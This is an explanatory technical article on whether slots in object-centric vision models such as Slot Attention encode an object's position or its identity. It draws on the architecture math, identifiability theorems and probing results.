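# Whether Object Slots in Vision Models Encode Position or Object Identity

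## What a slot is, and what position and identity mean

In object-centric learning, a model learns to represent an image as a small set of vectors called slots, ideally one for each object, without labels for what the objects are or where they are. This definition doesn't specify what information a slot contains about its object.

A photograph shows two identical red cars with a red boat between them. A model processes it, and one of the model's slots represents the car on the left. That slot is a list of numbers. The numbers might describe a red car and nothing else, or they might also include the car's coordinates in the picture. They might instead contain some mark that distinguishes this car from the other one without giving its location. A mixture of these is also possible. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025)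 uses a similar test image, with a third red car of a different brand, to make the objects hard to tell apart.

### From patches to slots

Many current object-centric models start from a vision transformer, the kind of network that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into a grid of equal squares called patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a patch token, which its layers repeatedly update with information from the other patches through an operation called self-attention. A token from a late layer can therefore describe much more than its own patch. The token for part of a car's red door, for instance, may carry information about the whole car.

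Self-attention takes no account of where a patch came from. If the network had only pixels to work with, a patch from the left car's door and the matching patch from the right car's door would produce the same token at every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues therefore add a position embedding to each patch vector before the first layer. This is a second vector that depends only on the patch's place in the grid. Patch *i* enters the network as

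*x*ᵢ*E* + *p*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the list of pixel values, *E* is a learned matrix and *p*ᵢ is the position embedding. The network learns the position embeddings during training, and at the outset they contain nothing about the two-dimensional layout of the image.

Because the model adds content and position together, both go into the same numbers, and no entry in the token is reserved for coordinates. We therefore can't determine what position information a token or slot contains by looking up a particular entry.

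Slots summarise the image more compactly than patch tokens do, since a model may have 196 tokens and only seven slots. The best-known way to produce slots is Slot Attention, an iterative procedure in which the slots compete for the features of the image. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. They took the features from a convolutional network, an older design than the vision transformer, and also added position embeddings to them. The more recent set-up in *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses patch tokens from a pretrained transformer as the features. With either kind of feature, a decoder network usually reconstructs the image or its features from the slots, and the reconstruction error trains the system without human labels for the objects.

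These slots are exchangeable, meaning that any of them can represent any object, and none is reserved for cars or boats. Locatello and colleagues liken them to object files, psychology's term for temporary records that each hold information about one object.

Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, say a slot should contain the object's location and extent, which in practice means a mask showing which pixels belong to it, and enough information to recover its other properties, such as colour and shape. On this view, a good slot should include position, so finding it there is no criticism of the model. The dispute is over whether slots contain much else, and what role position plays in them.

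### The binding problem

There is a reason for using several vectors instead of one. Imagine a network that represents a scene by switching on one feature for each property it detects. A red square next to a blue circle switches on red, square, blue and circle. So does a blue square next to a red circle. If the network represents a scene by adding up feature vectors, the trouble is plain arithmetic:

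(red + square) + (blue + circle) = (blue + square) + (red + circle)

Binding means representing which features belong to the same object, and the binding problem is how a system does so. A network can represent every feature in a scene correctly and still not represent which shape is red. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this failure with a red apple and a green pear, and uses an older name for it, the "superposition catastrophe".

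Slots offer the most direct way out. One vector holds red + square, another holds blue + circle, and the model never adds the two together. But there are others. Greff and colleagues also describe tensor products, in which the system multiplies each object's feature vector *f* by a tag vector *r* and adds up the resulting matrices:

*M* = *r*₁*f*₁ᵀ + *r*₂*f*₂ᵀ

With the tags (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first row of *M* is the first object's features and the second row is the second object's, so the matrix is a stack of two slots. The system can also recover each object's features from *M* with other tags, as long as they are linearly independent.

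A tag can be a location. A system could record red on the left, square on the left, blue on the right and circle on the right, then pair the features that share a location. This would bind the features correctly without any further notion of an object, which is why position comes up so often in arguments about whether a model represents objects.

The two cars raise a different difficulty. Even if a model binds their features perfectly, it ends up with two identical bundles, red + car, and binding alone doesn't determine which bundle belongs to which car.

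### Kind, instance and persistent identity

"Identity" is a slippery word in this literature, and authors use it for at least three things.

Kind identity is an object's category and appearance. It can be coarse, distinguishing a car from a boat, or fine, distinguishing two brands of red car. The two identical cars have the same kind identity at any level of detail. If their slots contain only kind identity, the slots are equal, and any calculation gives the same result from either one. The model can still count two cars because there are two slots, but it cannot use the contents of those slots to answer a question about the left-hand car.

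An object's instance identity is what distinguishes it from the other objects in the same image, even ones that look alike. In a still image, position can be enough to distinguish them. For example, if there are two red cars, the left one centred at pixel column 50 and the right one at column 170, "the red car at column 50" describes only the left car.

A model could also tell the two identical cars apart by marking one A and the other B. Because the cars look the same, the model must use their positions or surroundings at some stage to keep mark A on the left-hand car, but the mark itself need not contain coordinates. So telling the cars apart doesn't establish whether the model's slots contain their positions.

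Persistent identity means being the same object over time, even after moving or changing. Suppose the photograph is the first frame of a video in which the two red cars drive past each other and swap places. The last frame looks the same as the first, with a red car at column 50 and another at column 170. In a second video with the same first frame, the cars never move, so the last frame is the same too. A model that recorded only the kind and position of each object in the first and last frames would have identical records for both videos, even though in the first video the left-hand car is a different car by the end.

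If the cars move only a little from one frame to the next, a model can follow each car by matching it to the nearest car in the previous frame. Position is useful here only in combination with earlier positions, and the method can fail when both cars pass behind the boat at once. Greff and colleagues give the example of the game of cups and balls, in which an observer follows a ball under one of three identical cups while somebody shuffles them. Unless the observer has kept track of a cup, they can't tell from its current position whether the ball is under it.

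An individual can also change its appearance and remain the same individual. Greff and colleagues mention the fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog, which changes both his looks and his category but not who he is. A record of persistent identity therefore has to stay the same when an object moves and, at least in principle, when it becomes a different kind of thing.

Everyday examples tend to mix these senses. Li and colleagues contrast recognising "my coffee mug on the desk" with recognising just "a mug". The contrast is good for distinguishing kind identity from something more specific, but *my* mug is also the one I drank from yesterday, which is persistent identity, and "on the desk" identifies it by position. An experiment on a single image can test instance identity but can't directly test persistent identity.

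### What "a slot encodes position" can mean

The other troublesome word is "encodes". Somebody who says that the left-hand car's slot encodes position may be making any of three claims.

A slot can encode position in three senses. The first is that position can be read from the slot, meaning some procedure can recover the car's coordinates from the vector. The second is that the model uses the position information in the slot, so changing that information would change the model's behavior. The third is that the slot is tied to a place and would hold whatever object appears there. If the boat were on the left instead of the car, this slot would hold the boat.

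A slot can easily contain information that an outside observer can read but the model doesn't use. For example, it might contain the car's coordinates while the decoder gets all the spatial information it needs from another source.

Whether a slot is tied to a place is separate from whether it contains coordinates. A slot can follow one object around the image and contain that object's current coordinates in readable form. A slot tied to one place may contain no coordinates at all, which is possible in a design that Greff and colleagues call spatial slots, where each slot has a fixed spot in the image. If slot 12 always covers the upper left corner, its number already gives the place, so its contents could be just "red car". An object that moves far enough in such a model changes slots, which makes its persistent identity hard to maintain. Greff and colleagues distinguish spatial slots from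 instance slots, which are not specialized for any content (Slot Attention belongs here), and from category slots, which are each specialized for one kind of object. A model with a single category slot for cars could not represent the photograph, because it would have no slot for the second car.

Authors do not always keep these claims separate. Sabri and colleagues write of slots "anchored to specific positions", which sounds as if each slot takes whatever object is in a particular place. They mean that a slot must contain an object's absolute coordinates because the decoder has no other way to find out where to put the object. This is mainly a claim about what the slot contains and how the decoder uses it. It does not establish whether the same slot would accept a different object in the same place.

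### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from another model's internal vectors. To probe slots for position, they leave the main model unchanged, collect slots for many objects with known coordinates, and train the probe to predict each object's coordinates from its slot.

A probe tests only whether position can be read from the slot. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that the main model and the probe are trained in separate steps, and that the probe's success doesn't show whether the main model uses the same information. A probe's failure is not quite conclusive either, since a more powerful probe might have succeeded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between what an observer can decode from a vector and what the model later uses.

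An intervention is a change that researchers make to a model's input or internal vectors to see how its output changes. To test whether the model uses position, they could alter the part of the left-hand car's slot that seems to carry its coordinates and look at where the decoder then draws the car. If the car moves but otherwise stays the same, the decoder relies on that part of the slot for position. Changing position alone is hard. Barez and colleagues warn that one edit may affect several features at once, and if the car also turned blue, the experiment would be much harder to interpret.

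To test whether a slot is tied to a place, researchers can exchange the left-hand car and the boat in the image, run the model again, and check what the slot now holds. The slot stayed with the place if it holds the boat, and with the object if it holds the car in its new location. Exchanging the two cars would not work, because they are identical and the still image would not change. Slot Attention starts its slots from random values, so a slot may take a different object in the second run by chance. Researchers therefore have to start each slot from the same values in both runs to identify it as the same slot.

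## What the architecture forces a slot to carry

Some of what a slot contains can be worked out from the model's equations, without training a probe or editing a slot. The encoder has to separate objects that may look alike, and the decoder has to reconstruct each object in its original location. Both tasks can require position information, but for different reasons, so removing the need in one does not remove it in the other.

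### How Slot Attention works

Slot Attention turns *N* feature vectors *x*ᵢ, one per patch, into *K* slots *s*ⱼ. Locatello and colleagues draw the initial slots from a single Gaussian whose mean and spread the model learns in training, so the slots differ only by chance before the first attention step.

Three learned matrices *A*, *B* and *C* give every patch a key and a value, and every slot a query:

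*k*ᵢ = *Ax*ᵢ,  *v*ᵢ = *Bx*ᵢ,  *q*ⱼ = *Cs*ⱼ

Keys and queries determine which slot gets which patch, and the value is what the slot receives from it. The score for patch *i* and slot *j* is the dot product of key and query, divided by the square root of their dimension *D*:

*m*ᵢⱼ = *k*ᵢ · *q*ⱼ / √*D*

A softmax over the slots turns these scores into shares:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*m*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*m*ᵢₗ), where *l* runs over the slots

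The shares of each patch add up to 1, so slots compete for it, and a patch that goes mostly to one slot has little left for the others. Ordinary attention normalises over the inputs instead, which would make each slot's shares independent of every other slot's. When the designers tried that version, performance dropped significantly.

Next, each slot takes a weighted mean of the values, with its shares rescaled to add up to 1 over the patches:

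*w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ / Σₗ *a*ₗⱼ, where *l* runs over the patches

*u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ

Finally, a small learned network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) combines *u*ⱼ with the slot's previous value. A second small network may then adjust the result. The updated slots produce new queries, and the procedure repeats, for three iterations in the original experiments.

### Where position enters

These formulas do not refer to a patch's position. Locatello and colleagues prove that reordering the input vectors leaves the slots unchanged, and that reordering the starting slots reorders the final ones in the same way. If each feature vector described only the contents of its own patch, shuffling the patches in the photograph of the two cars would not change the slots, given the same starting values.

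Position information is therefore "not directly accessible" to the module, as Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues write in *Supplementary Material for Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, so they add it to the image features. Each location in the feature map gets four numbers between 0 and 1, its distances to the four borders. A learned linear map converts these into a vector of the same length as the image feature, and the model adds the two vectors. A small network then processes each location separately, so the keys and values can depend nonlinearly on the coordinates. *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (2023) describes image features with position embeddings as the most common input to Slot Attention.

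A model built on a vision transformer may not need this extra step, since the transformer has already mixed position embeddings into its patch tokens. *iSEE* (2026), a paper on following hidden objects through video, cites work by Pawlowsky and colleagues and notes that features from DINO, a widely used family of vision transformers that learn without labels, carry position. An "appearance" vector computed from those features therefore contains position information too. Slots can carry position even when the slot module isn't given coordinates.

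If the values contain coordinates, the slot almost automatically contains them too, because it is a mean of the values. If a slot's share is close to 1 for the patches of one car and close to 0 elsewhere, averaging the coordinates of those patches gives the centre of the car. To avoid this, the model would have to learn either a matrix *B* that discards coordinates or a later step that removes them. The object's extent is harder to encode. A narrow object and a wide one with the same centre have the same mean coordinate, so the average can distinguish them only if the values also contain something like squared coordinates.

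### Four identical red patches

An example shows what the coordinates do. An image contains two identical red objects on a line, each two patches wide. The left object's patches are at −4.5 and −3.5, and the right object's are at 3.5 and 4.5. Two slots should take one object each.

To keep the arithmetic short, we use the raw vectors as keys, values and queries, drop the division by √*D*, and set each slot to its weighted mean *u*ⱼ. This is close to a simplified version that Locatello and colleagues tested, which turns Slot Attention into a form of soft k-means, a standard clustering method. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-drawn scenes with up to six simple shapes, it scored 75.5% on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well predicted object masks agree with the true ones, with 0 as chance level. The full version scored 98.8%, so the simplified version is much less accurate but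 still groups objects.

With content alone, every patch has the same feature, the number 1 for "red". If the two slots start at 0.2 and 0.9, their scores are 0.2 and 0.9 for every patch, and the softmax gives the first slot 33% of each patch and the second slot 67%. Because each slot's share is the same for every patch, its weights are ¼ for each of the four patches, and both slots become 1. From then on they split every patch evenly.

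The learned matrices and the GRU don't change this. The GRU can keep the two slots different from each other because it retains part of their different starting values. But the four patches still have identical keys, so the slots divide all four in the same ratio, and neither slot can take the left-hand object and leave the right-hand one.

Now add the coordinate, so that the patch at *p* has the feature (1, *p*), and start the slots at (0, −1) and (0, +1). The scores are −*p* and +*p*, and the slot that starts at +1 receives the share 1/(1 + exp(−2*p*)) of each patch:

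| Patch at | Share of the slot starting at −1 | Share of the slot starting at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| −3.5 | 0.9991 | 0.0009 |
| 3.5 | 0.0009 | 0.9991 |
| 4.5 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

The weighted means are (1, −3.996) and (1, 3.996) after one round, and (1, −4.000) and (1, 4.000) after two. Each slot has an object, and the slots' contents differ only in position.

The starting values can also lie on the same side of zero. For example, +1 and +2 give about −3.85 and 3.85 after the first round. But the values must differ, because two slots that start out equal receive equal shares of everything and stay equal. The random start makes the slots differ, and the coordinates distinguish patches that would otherwise be identical.

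The algorithm can give two identical objects separate slots that don't contain exact coordinates, but it can't separate the objects without using position at all. Suppose the keys include the coordinate and the values don't. The first round sorts the patches as before, but both slots then receive only "red". In the simplified version the slots become equal, and the separation is lost by the second round. With a GRU, the slots could keep some of their starting values, −1 and +1, and stay apart. Each slot would then contain a leftover bias toward one side of the image rather than a measured position.

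The calculation also uses no information about what counts as an object. If the four patches showed the two ends of one long red bar with its middle hidden behind a tree, the arithmetic would be the same and would split the bar between two slots. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the module doesn't distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by region, and that only the training task pushes it towards objects. In some of their failed training runs, the module divided the images into stripes.

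Raw coordinates also work poorly when there is a third object in the middle. If its patches are at 0 and the slots start at −1, 0 and +1, all three scores are zero, so each slot gets a third of the object in every round. A learned transformation of the coordinates can fix this, which is one reason the networks around the attention step matter.

A trained model can do what the toy version does. In a supervised experiment, Locatello and colleagues had a small network read each slot on its own and report the object's properties and its place in the scene, with coordinates between −3 and 3. One test image contained two identical large blue cylinders that partly overlapped. After three rounds, the model described both correctly and placed them 0.34 and 0.07 units from their true positions. The same network reads every slot, so the different locations must have come from the slots. The image was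 hand-picked and the model was trained to report positions, so the result shows that slots can hold coordinates for identical objects, but not that they do so without such training.

### The same symmetry inside a vision transformer

Li and colleagues prove a closely related result for self-attention. Take two patches *i* and *j* with the same pixels and the same position embedding. Their input vectors are equal, so their queries, keys and values are equal too. Both therefore have the same score with every patch *n* in the image:

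*q*ᵢ · *k*ₙ = *q*ⱼ · *k*ₙ for all *n*

Equal scores give equal attention weights, so both patches receive the same weighted sum of the same values. Everything else in a transformer layer acts on each token separately, so the two tokens are still equal after the layer. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so they remain equal through the final one.

Without position embeddings, self-attention cannot use the surroundings to tell the two cars apart, because it treats the image as an unordered collection of patches, and that collection is the same for both cars. Even if only the left-hand car is next to the boat, being "next to" something is a fact about position. A convolutional network combines each location with its neighbours, so it picks up local surroundings without explicit coordinates.

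The proof does not establish whether coordinates are still readable in the final tokens, since the network may have replaced them with some other mark. It also covers only exact duplicates, and Li and colleagues note that identical patches are rare in natural images. Two real cars of the same model usually differ a little in lighting or angle, and a network could in principle use those differences to separate them.

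### What a context-free decoder needs

The second source of pressure is reconstruction, which applies even to an image with a single object. *Improving Object-centric Learning with Query Optimization* (2022) lists two common ways of turning slots back into images: mixture-based decoders, which decode the slots and blend the results, and autoregressive transformers, which produce the output piece by piece. Sabri and colleagues make a distinction that is more useful for the question of position, between context-free decoders, which reconstruct the image or its features from the slots and fixed coordinates alone, and context-aware decoders, which also receive features of the image being reconstructed.

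The spatial broadcast decoder that Locatello and colleagues use decodes each slot separately, with the same network. It copies the slot to every point of a grid and adds a position embedding at each point. A convolutional network then produces a colour and a mask score for every pixel, and a softmax over the slots turns the mask scores into blending weights. The grid coordinates are fixed, so they identify the pixel being drawn but contain no information about where an object was in the image, which the slot therefore has to supply.

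Suppose two images differ only in the place of one object, and both yield the same slots. A context-free decoder then produces one output *ŷ* for both, although the correct outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂ differ. Its total squared error is

‖*ŷ* − *y*₁‖² + ‖*ŷ* − *y*₂‖² = 2‖*ŷ* − (*y*₁ + *y*₂)/2‖² + ½‖*y*₁ − *y*₂‖²

The first term on the right is never negative, so the total is at least ½‖*y*₁ − *y*₂‖² for any decoder, however large. The best output is the average of the two images, which shows a half-faded object in each place.

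For example, suppose a red object covers two pixels in a row of ten, at the left end in one image and at the right end in another. Pixels have the value 1 where the object lies and 0 elsewhere. The images differ in four pixels, so their squared distance is 4. The best single output for both images has 0.5 in those four pixels, which gives an error of 1 for each image and 2 in total.

Sabri and colleagues use this reasoning to claim that a slot must contain absolute coordinates as well as appearance, which they call "spatial entanglement". The calculation supports only the weaker claim that the slots must differ when the object moves, or else reconstruction error increases. The increase is small if the object is small or moves only slightly, so training may tolerate imprecise positions. The difference also doesn't have to look like a pair of coordinates, as long as the decoder can interpret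 it.

The bound also applies to the set of slots as a whole, not to the slot of the object that moved. Consider a plain red square on a green background. The square's slot could make the decoder output red with a mask score of 0 at every pixel. The background's slot could produce green with a score of +10 everywhere except in a square hole, where the score is −10. Blending the two draws a red square in the hole. The square's slot is then the same for every position, and the background's slot encodes where the square is.

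This trick fails once the object has details, such as a car's windows and wheels. The broadcast decoder computes a slot's colour at each pixel from only that slot and the pixel's coordinates, so the slot that draws the windows has to change if they are to move with the car. The slot's number can't encode the position instead, because reordering the slots leaves the blended image unchanged. There is therefore good reason to expect a realistic object's own slot to contain its position, but that reason depends on this particular decoder and on the object having some internal structure.

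### Why a context-aware decoder escapes the argument

A context-aware decoder receives different features for the two images, so it can produce different outputs from the same slots. The slots could encode only "red car" for both images, with the features providing the car's position.

The decoder of Sabri and colleagues is a transformer that predicts patch features in reading order, from the top left to the bottom right. For patch *i* it uses the slots *S* and the true features of all earlier patches in the same image:

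*ĥ*ᵢ = Decoder(*S*, *h*₁, …, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Once the earlier features include the top of a car, the decoder can predict that more of the car probably follows below it, so it no longer needs a slot to supply the coordinates of every wheel.

In theory, a decoder that sees earlier features is still partly subject to the error bound. At the first patch where the two images differ, all the earlier features are the same, so if the slots are the same too, the decoder must make the same prediction for both images. The error bound then applies to that one patch. In practice, a vision transformer's tokens already contain information about other parts of the image, so the earlier features are unlikely to be exactly equal, and the slots may be under little pressure to encode the difference.

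The decoder can also have too much context. Sabri and colleagues point out that a powerful decoder may rely on the earlier features instead of the slots, in which case training does little to make the slots encode anything, including the object's appearance. They mention that Kakogeorgiou and colleagues counter this by changing the order of the patches, so that the decoder has to use the slots more.

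Slots can still encode position even if the decoder doesn't need it from them. Sabri and colleagues describe their model's slots as position-invariant, and test this by holding slots fixed while the image changes. Their argument from the architecture, though, shows only that the decoder doesn't need the slots to supply coordinates. The patch tokens that go into Slot Attention still carry position, and the encoder still has to separate the two identical cars. For one slot to hold the left-hand car and another the right-hand car, something derived from position has to distinguish them during the competition between slots, whichever decoder follows.

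### What the identifiability theorems guarantee

The slots often have to contain position, but the argument so far doesn't establish how a slot stores it, and in particular whether the model keeps position separate from appearance. An identifiability theorem might settle this. Such theorems give conditions under which a model that learns without labels must recover the true description of a scene, up to certain ambiguities.

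In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) assume that every object has a true description *z*ₖ, a short list of numbers for properties such as size, colour and location. An unknown function *f* turns the descriptions of all the objects into an image. The function must be smooth and reversible, so the image completely determines the descriptions. It must also meet two other conditions.

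Brady and colleagues call the first condition compositionality, meaning that each pixel depends on at most one object's description. The second, irreducibility, prevents one description from covering two separate objects. It requires that any two parts of an object share some information, which they measure in their proof by counting the independent ways in which the pixels can change. Suppose a car's front half depends on the car's position and the front's colour, and its back half on the same position and the back's colour. Each half can change in two independent ways. Together they can change in only three, because they share a position, whereas two separate objects, each with its own position and colour, could change in four. In this example, shared position makes the car a single object. Brady and colleagues compare irreducibility to the Gestalt law of common fate, by which people group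 things that move together, and add that shared colour or texture can play the same part.

Under these conditions they prove that a smooth, reversible model whose own decoder is compositional must put each object in exactly one slot. For every true description there is one learned slot *s*ⱼ such that

*s*ⱼ = *h*ₖ(*z*ₖ)

where *h*ₖ is some smooth, reversible function. A second theorem turns this into a training objective. The model has to reach zero on the sum of the reconstruction error and a penalty, which is positive whenever two slots influence the same pixel.

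Because *h*ₖ is reversible, the learned slot keeps everything in the true description. That description must include location, because *f* could not otherwise draw objects in different places, so the slot does too. A slot that encoded only appearance would violate the theorem's conditions.

But *h*ₖ may scramble the description as it likes. Take an object with appearance *a* = 0.8 and position *p* = 0.3, and let the learned slot be

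(*a* + *p*, *a* − *p*) = (1.1, 0.5)

The slot (1.1, 0.5) meets the guarantee because half the sum of its entries is 0.8 and half their difference is 0.3. Moving the object by 0.1 changes the slot to (1.2, 0.4), so neither entry alone encodes position. The theorem also holds for the slot (0.8, 0.3), and for slots that mix the two values in more complicated ways that no linear formula could undo.

Compositionality doesn't help here because it separates objects by the pixels they affect, and a car's colour and position affect the same pixels. A pixel is red both because the car is red and because the car is there. Brady and colleagues leave recovering individual attributes to future work, and say it would require changing compositionality.

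The theorem does not cover persistent identity. If *z*ₖ included a number indicating which of two identical cars this one is, changing that number would not change a still image. The image would then no longer determine the description, so *f* would not be reversible. In this setting, the two cars differ only in position.

*Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention* (Kori, Locatello and colleagues, 2024) makes its main assumption about how slots are distributed over the dataset, rather than how the decoder draws them. Each slot in its algorithm is a Gaussian distribution with its own mean, spread and weight, and the algorithm assigns patches according to how probable each key is under each slot. With equal spreads and weights, a slot centred on the middle object in the earlier example would get the largest share of it. Averaging these distributions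 over all images gives one large mixture of Gaussians. Kori and colleagues state that, under this mixture assumption, slots are identifiable up to reordering and an affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). Their result extends to decoders that don't simply add up one picture per slot.

This guarantee is tighter than identifiability up to an arbitrary smooth function. It suggests that if a linear probe can read position from the slots of one training run, a linear probe should also be able to read it from the slots of another. It still doesn't separate position from appearance, because the step from (*a*, *p*) to (*a* + *p*, *a* − *p*) is a matrix multiplication, which Kori and colleagues' result also allows.

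How far the theorems apply to existing models is another matter. Brady and colleagues list several ways in which real images and models break their assumptions:

- Translucent and reflective objects let two descriptions influence the same pixel, and so do the borders where one object covers another.
- Most decoders give the same image when the slots change order, so the image doesn't fully determine the ordered list of slots.
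- The proof needs slots with exactly as many dimensions as the true descriptions. In the authors' own tests the objects had five properties and the slots 16 dimensions.

The slots' extra capacity may affect what they contain. On the paper's slot identifiability score, slots in trained models also appeared to store information about objects other than their own, which the decoder presumably did not use.

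*Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) describes the output of Slot Attention as a "disentangled, object-centric summary of the scene". The theory supports reading this as objects being disentangled from one another, but neither theorem gives any reason to expect a model to separate an object's position from its appearance unless it is designed to. Invariant Slot Attention builds in that separation by giving each slot its own coordinate frame.

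## What probes read from slots

The architecture gives reasons to expect slots to encode position, but only measurement can show what a trained slot contains. Researchers usually train a probe to predict each object's properties from its slot. Slots come in no fixed order, so researchers must match them to objects before scoring the predictions, and how they do this affects the scores more than one might expect.

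### Pairing slots with objects

Dittadi and colleagues score how poorly each slot matches each object, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. They compare two ways of scoring. In mask matching, the score is lower the better the slot's mask agrees with the object's true mask. In loss matching, the score is the probe's error, so a slot tends to go to whichever object the probe's prediction fits best. Their main results use loss matching.

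Loss matching can reward a probe that has no information. Suppose two objects lie at random points on a line of length 1, and the probe always guesses ⅓ and ⅔, whatever the image. Loss matching gives the lower guess to the object further left. The usual score for a numerical property is explained variance:

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. With two objects, the squared error is 1/18 and the variance is 1/12, so the blind guesses score ⅓. With *n* objects and *n* evenly spaced guesses, the score is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 0.71 for six objects.

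The example exaggerates the effect, because real matching also counts errors in colour and shape. But Dittadi and colleagues noticed the same effect in the variational autoencoders (VAEs) they used for comparison, which summarise the whole image in one vector. A probe on that vector predicts all the objects at once, so it can give a different fixed guess for each. This is largely why the VAEs' position scores looked respectable.

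Slots are better protected because the same probe reads each one separately, so a probe that ignores its input makes the same guess for every slot. However, slots can differ for reasons unrelated to the image, such as their random starting values, and a probe could turn those differences into spread-out guesses. Mask matching prevents this by pairing slots with objects before the probe predicts anything.

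Mask matching has its own errors. In *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022) outlined the region each slot attended to and used the region's centre to choose the matching object. They warn that when the outlines are crude, a slot may get the labels of a nearby object.

Matching a slot to the wrong object's labels lowers the probe's score for position much less than its score for appearance. Suppose a probe reads every slot perfectly, but one slot in ten has the labels of a neighbour a tenth of the image width away. Explained variance for horizontal position falls only to 0.99, while accuracy for colour falls to about 91% if there are eight equally common colours. Position then appears to be better encoded than colour, even though the slots encode both perfectly.

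Spies and colleagues also kept only slots whose region was a single piece and not too large. This removes background slots, but also slots that attend to scattered parts of the image. The scores therefore cover only slots that had already isolated a compact region.

### Position beside colour, shape and size

Dittadi and colleagues carefully compared four models, but their study is now mainly of historical interest because all its images are synthetic and its models predate slots built on large pretrained transformers. The models were Slot Attention; MONet and GENESIS, which produce their slots one after another; and SPACE, which ties slots to the cells of a grid. They trained each model ten times on each of five datasets, three of which have coordinate labels: CLEVR6, Multi-dSprites (flat coloured shapes on grey) and Tetrominoes (three Tetris pieces on black).

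The probes were trained on the slots of 10,000 images and tested on 2,000 others. A probe with one hidden layer predicted most properties accurately in most cases. Larger probes usually added little, with some exceptions. For Slot Attention on CLEVR6, colour and shape were much easier to read with a hidden layer than with a linear probe. The only exception mentioned for location is SPACE on Multi-dSprites. This suggests that Slot Attention stores position in at least as simple a form as appearance, although the paper gives these exceptions only as examples.

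Dittadi and colleagues also gave one object in each scene a new colour or texture, then tested the probes on its other properties. Predictions often became much worse for that object but barely changed for the others. Retraining the probes on the altered scenes didn't help much, so the slots had probably become less informative. In CLEVR6, the remaining properties were shape, size and the two coordinates. If slots stored position entirely apart from appearance, a new texture should have left position readable. But the summary pools all the properties, so the damage may have been mostly to shape and size.

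Spies and colleagues report exact probe scores for position and other properties. They trained Slot Attention to reconstruct images through a spatial broadcast decoder, then collected 20,000 slots and probed them with boosted decision trees. Sort-of-CLEVR images show six flat circles and squares, while the images they made for the Relations Game show Tetris-like pieces in three sizes. Of their two models, the small one uses a coarser grid of image features than the large one.

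| Model and dataset | *x* | *y* | Shape | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Sort-of-CLEVR | 93 | 92 | 90 | 92 | – |
| Large, Sort-of-CLEVR | 95 | 95 | 96 | 91 | – |
| Small, Relations Game | 77 | 75 | – | – | 51 |
| Large, Relations Game | 84 | 86 | – | – | 69 |

On Sort-of-CLEVR, the probe could read both an object's position and its appearance from the slots. The argument about context-free decoders predicts this mixture.

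The scores of 95 for position and 91 for colour do not show that the slots encode position better. Spies and colleagues call all these scores accuracy, but a coordinate is a continuous number, so the figures for *x* and *y* are probably explained variance in percent. For objects spread evenly across the image, an explained variance of 0.95 means a typical error of 6.5% of the image width. With that error, a probe used to place objects in one of eight equal columns would be correct only about 65% of the time.

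Researchers could put position and colour on the same scale by sorting positions into as many equally common bins as there are colours. They should also account for guessing. A random guess at size in the Relations Game is right 33% of the time, so the large model's 69% accuracy is about halfway between chance and a perfect score.

### Whether position has its own dimensions

A probe can score well on position even if the slot doesn't store position separately from appearance. In the earlier example, one slot stored appearance *a* and position *p* as (*a*, *p*), and another stored them as (*a* + *p*, *a* − *p*). A linear probe can recover *p* from either slot.

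To distinguish such cases, Spies and colleagues looked at how much the decision trees relied on each entry of the slot when predicting each property. They summarised these reliances with two scores devised by Eastwood and Williams. One measures whether each entry serves only one property, and the other whether each property depends on only one entry. For a single entry, let *r*ₖ be the share of its importance that goes to property *k*, out of *F* properties. Its score is

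1 + Σₖ *r*ₖ log *r*ₖ / log *F*

The score is 1 if the entry encodes only one property and 0 if it encodes all of them equally. The slot (*a*, *p*) therefore scores 1, and (*a* + *p*, *a* − *p*) scores 0.

On Sort-of-CLEVR, the large model scored 0.49 for "completeness" and 0.82 for "disentanglement", and the small model scored 0.40 and 0.62. On the Relations Game, the large model scored 0.43 and 0.62, and the small model scored 0.33 and 0.55. Spies and colleagues define completeness as each entry encoding one property and disentanglement as each property being encoded by one entry. This appears to be the reverse of how Eastwood and Williams use the terms, so it is unclear which score measures which property.

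Both scores average over all properties, so neither is specific to position. A middling value can occur even when position is completely separate from appearance. Suppose one entry stores only *x* + *y* and another stores only *x* − *y*. Each entry is equally useful for predicting *x* and *y* but useless for predicting the other two properties, colour and shape, so each scores 0.5. Scoring *x* and *y* together as a single property would avoid this.

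Spies and colleagues found that the slot entries most closely tied to position map roughly linearly to the true coordinates "up to a rotation". From the full pattern of importances, they concluded that position is "strongly disentangled". They expected this of slots trained with a spatial broadcast decoder, so it may not hold for slots trained in other ways. They also suspect that wrong matches account for most of the difference in measured disentanglement between their small and large models.

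The slot identifiability score of Brady and colleagues instead measures how well slots separate one object from another. It is *S*₁ minus *S*₂, where *S*₁ is how well a probe predicts an object's properties from its best-matching slot, and *S*₂ is how well another probe predicts them from the second-best match. A slot that describes one object well and the others not at all gets a high score.

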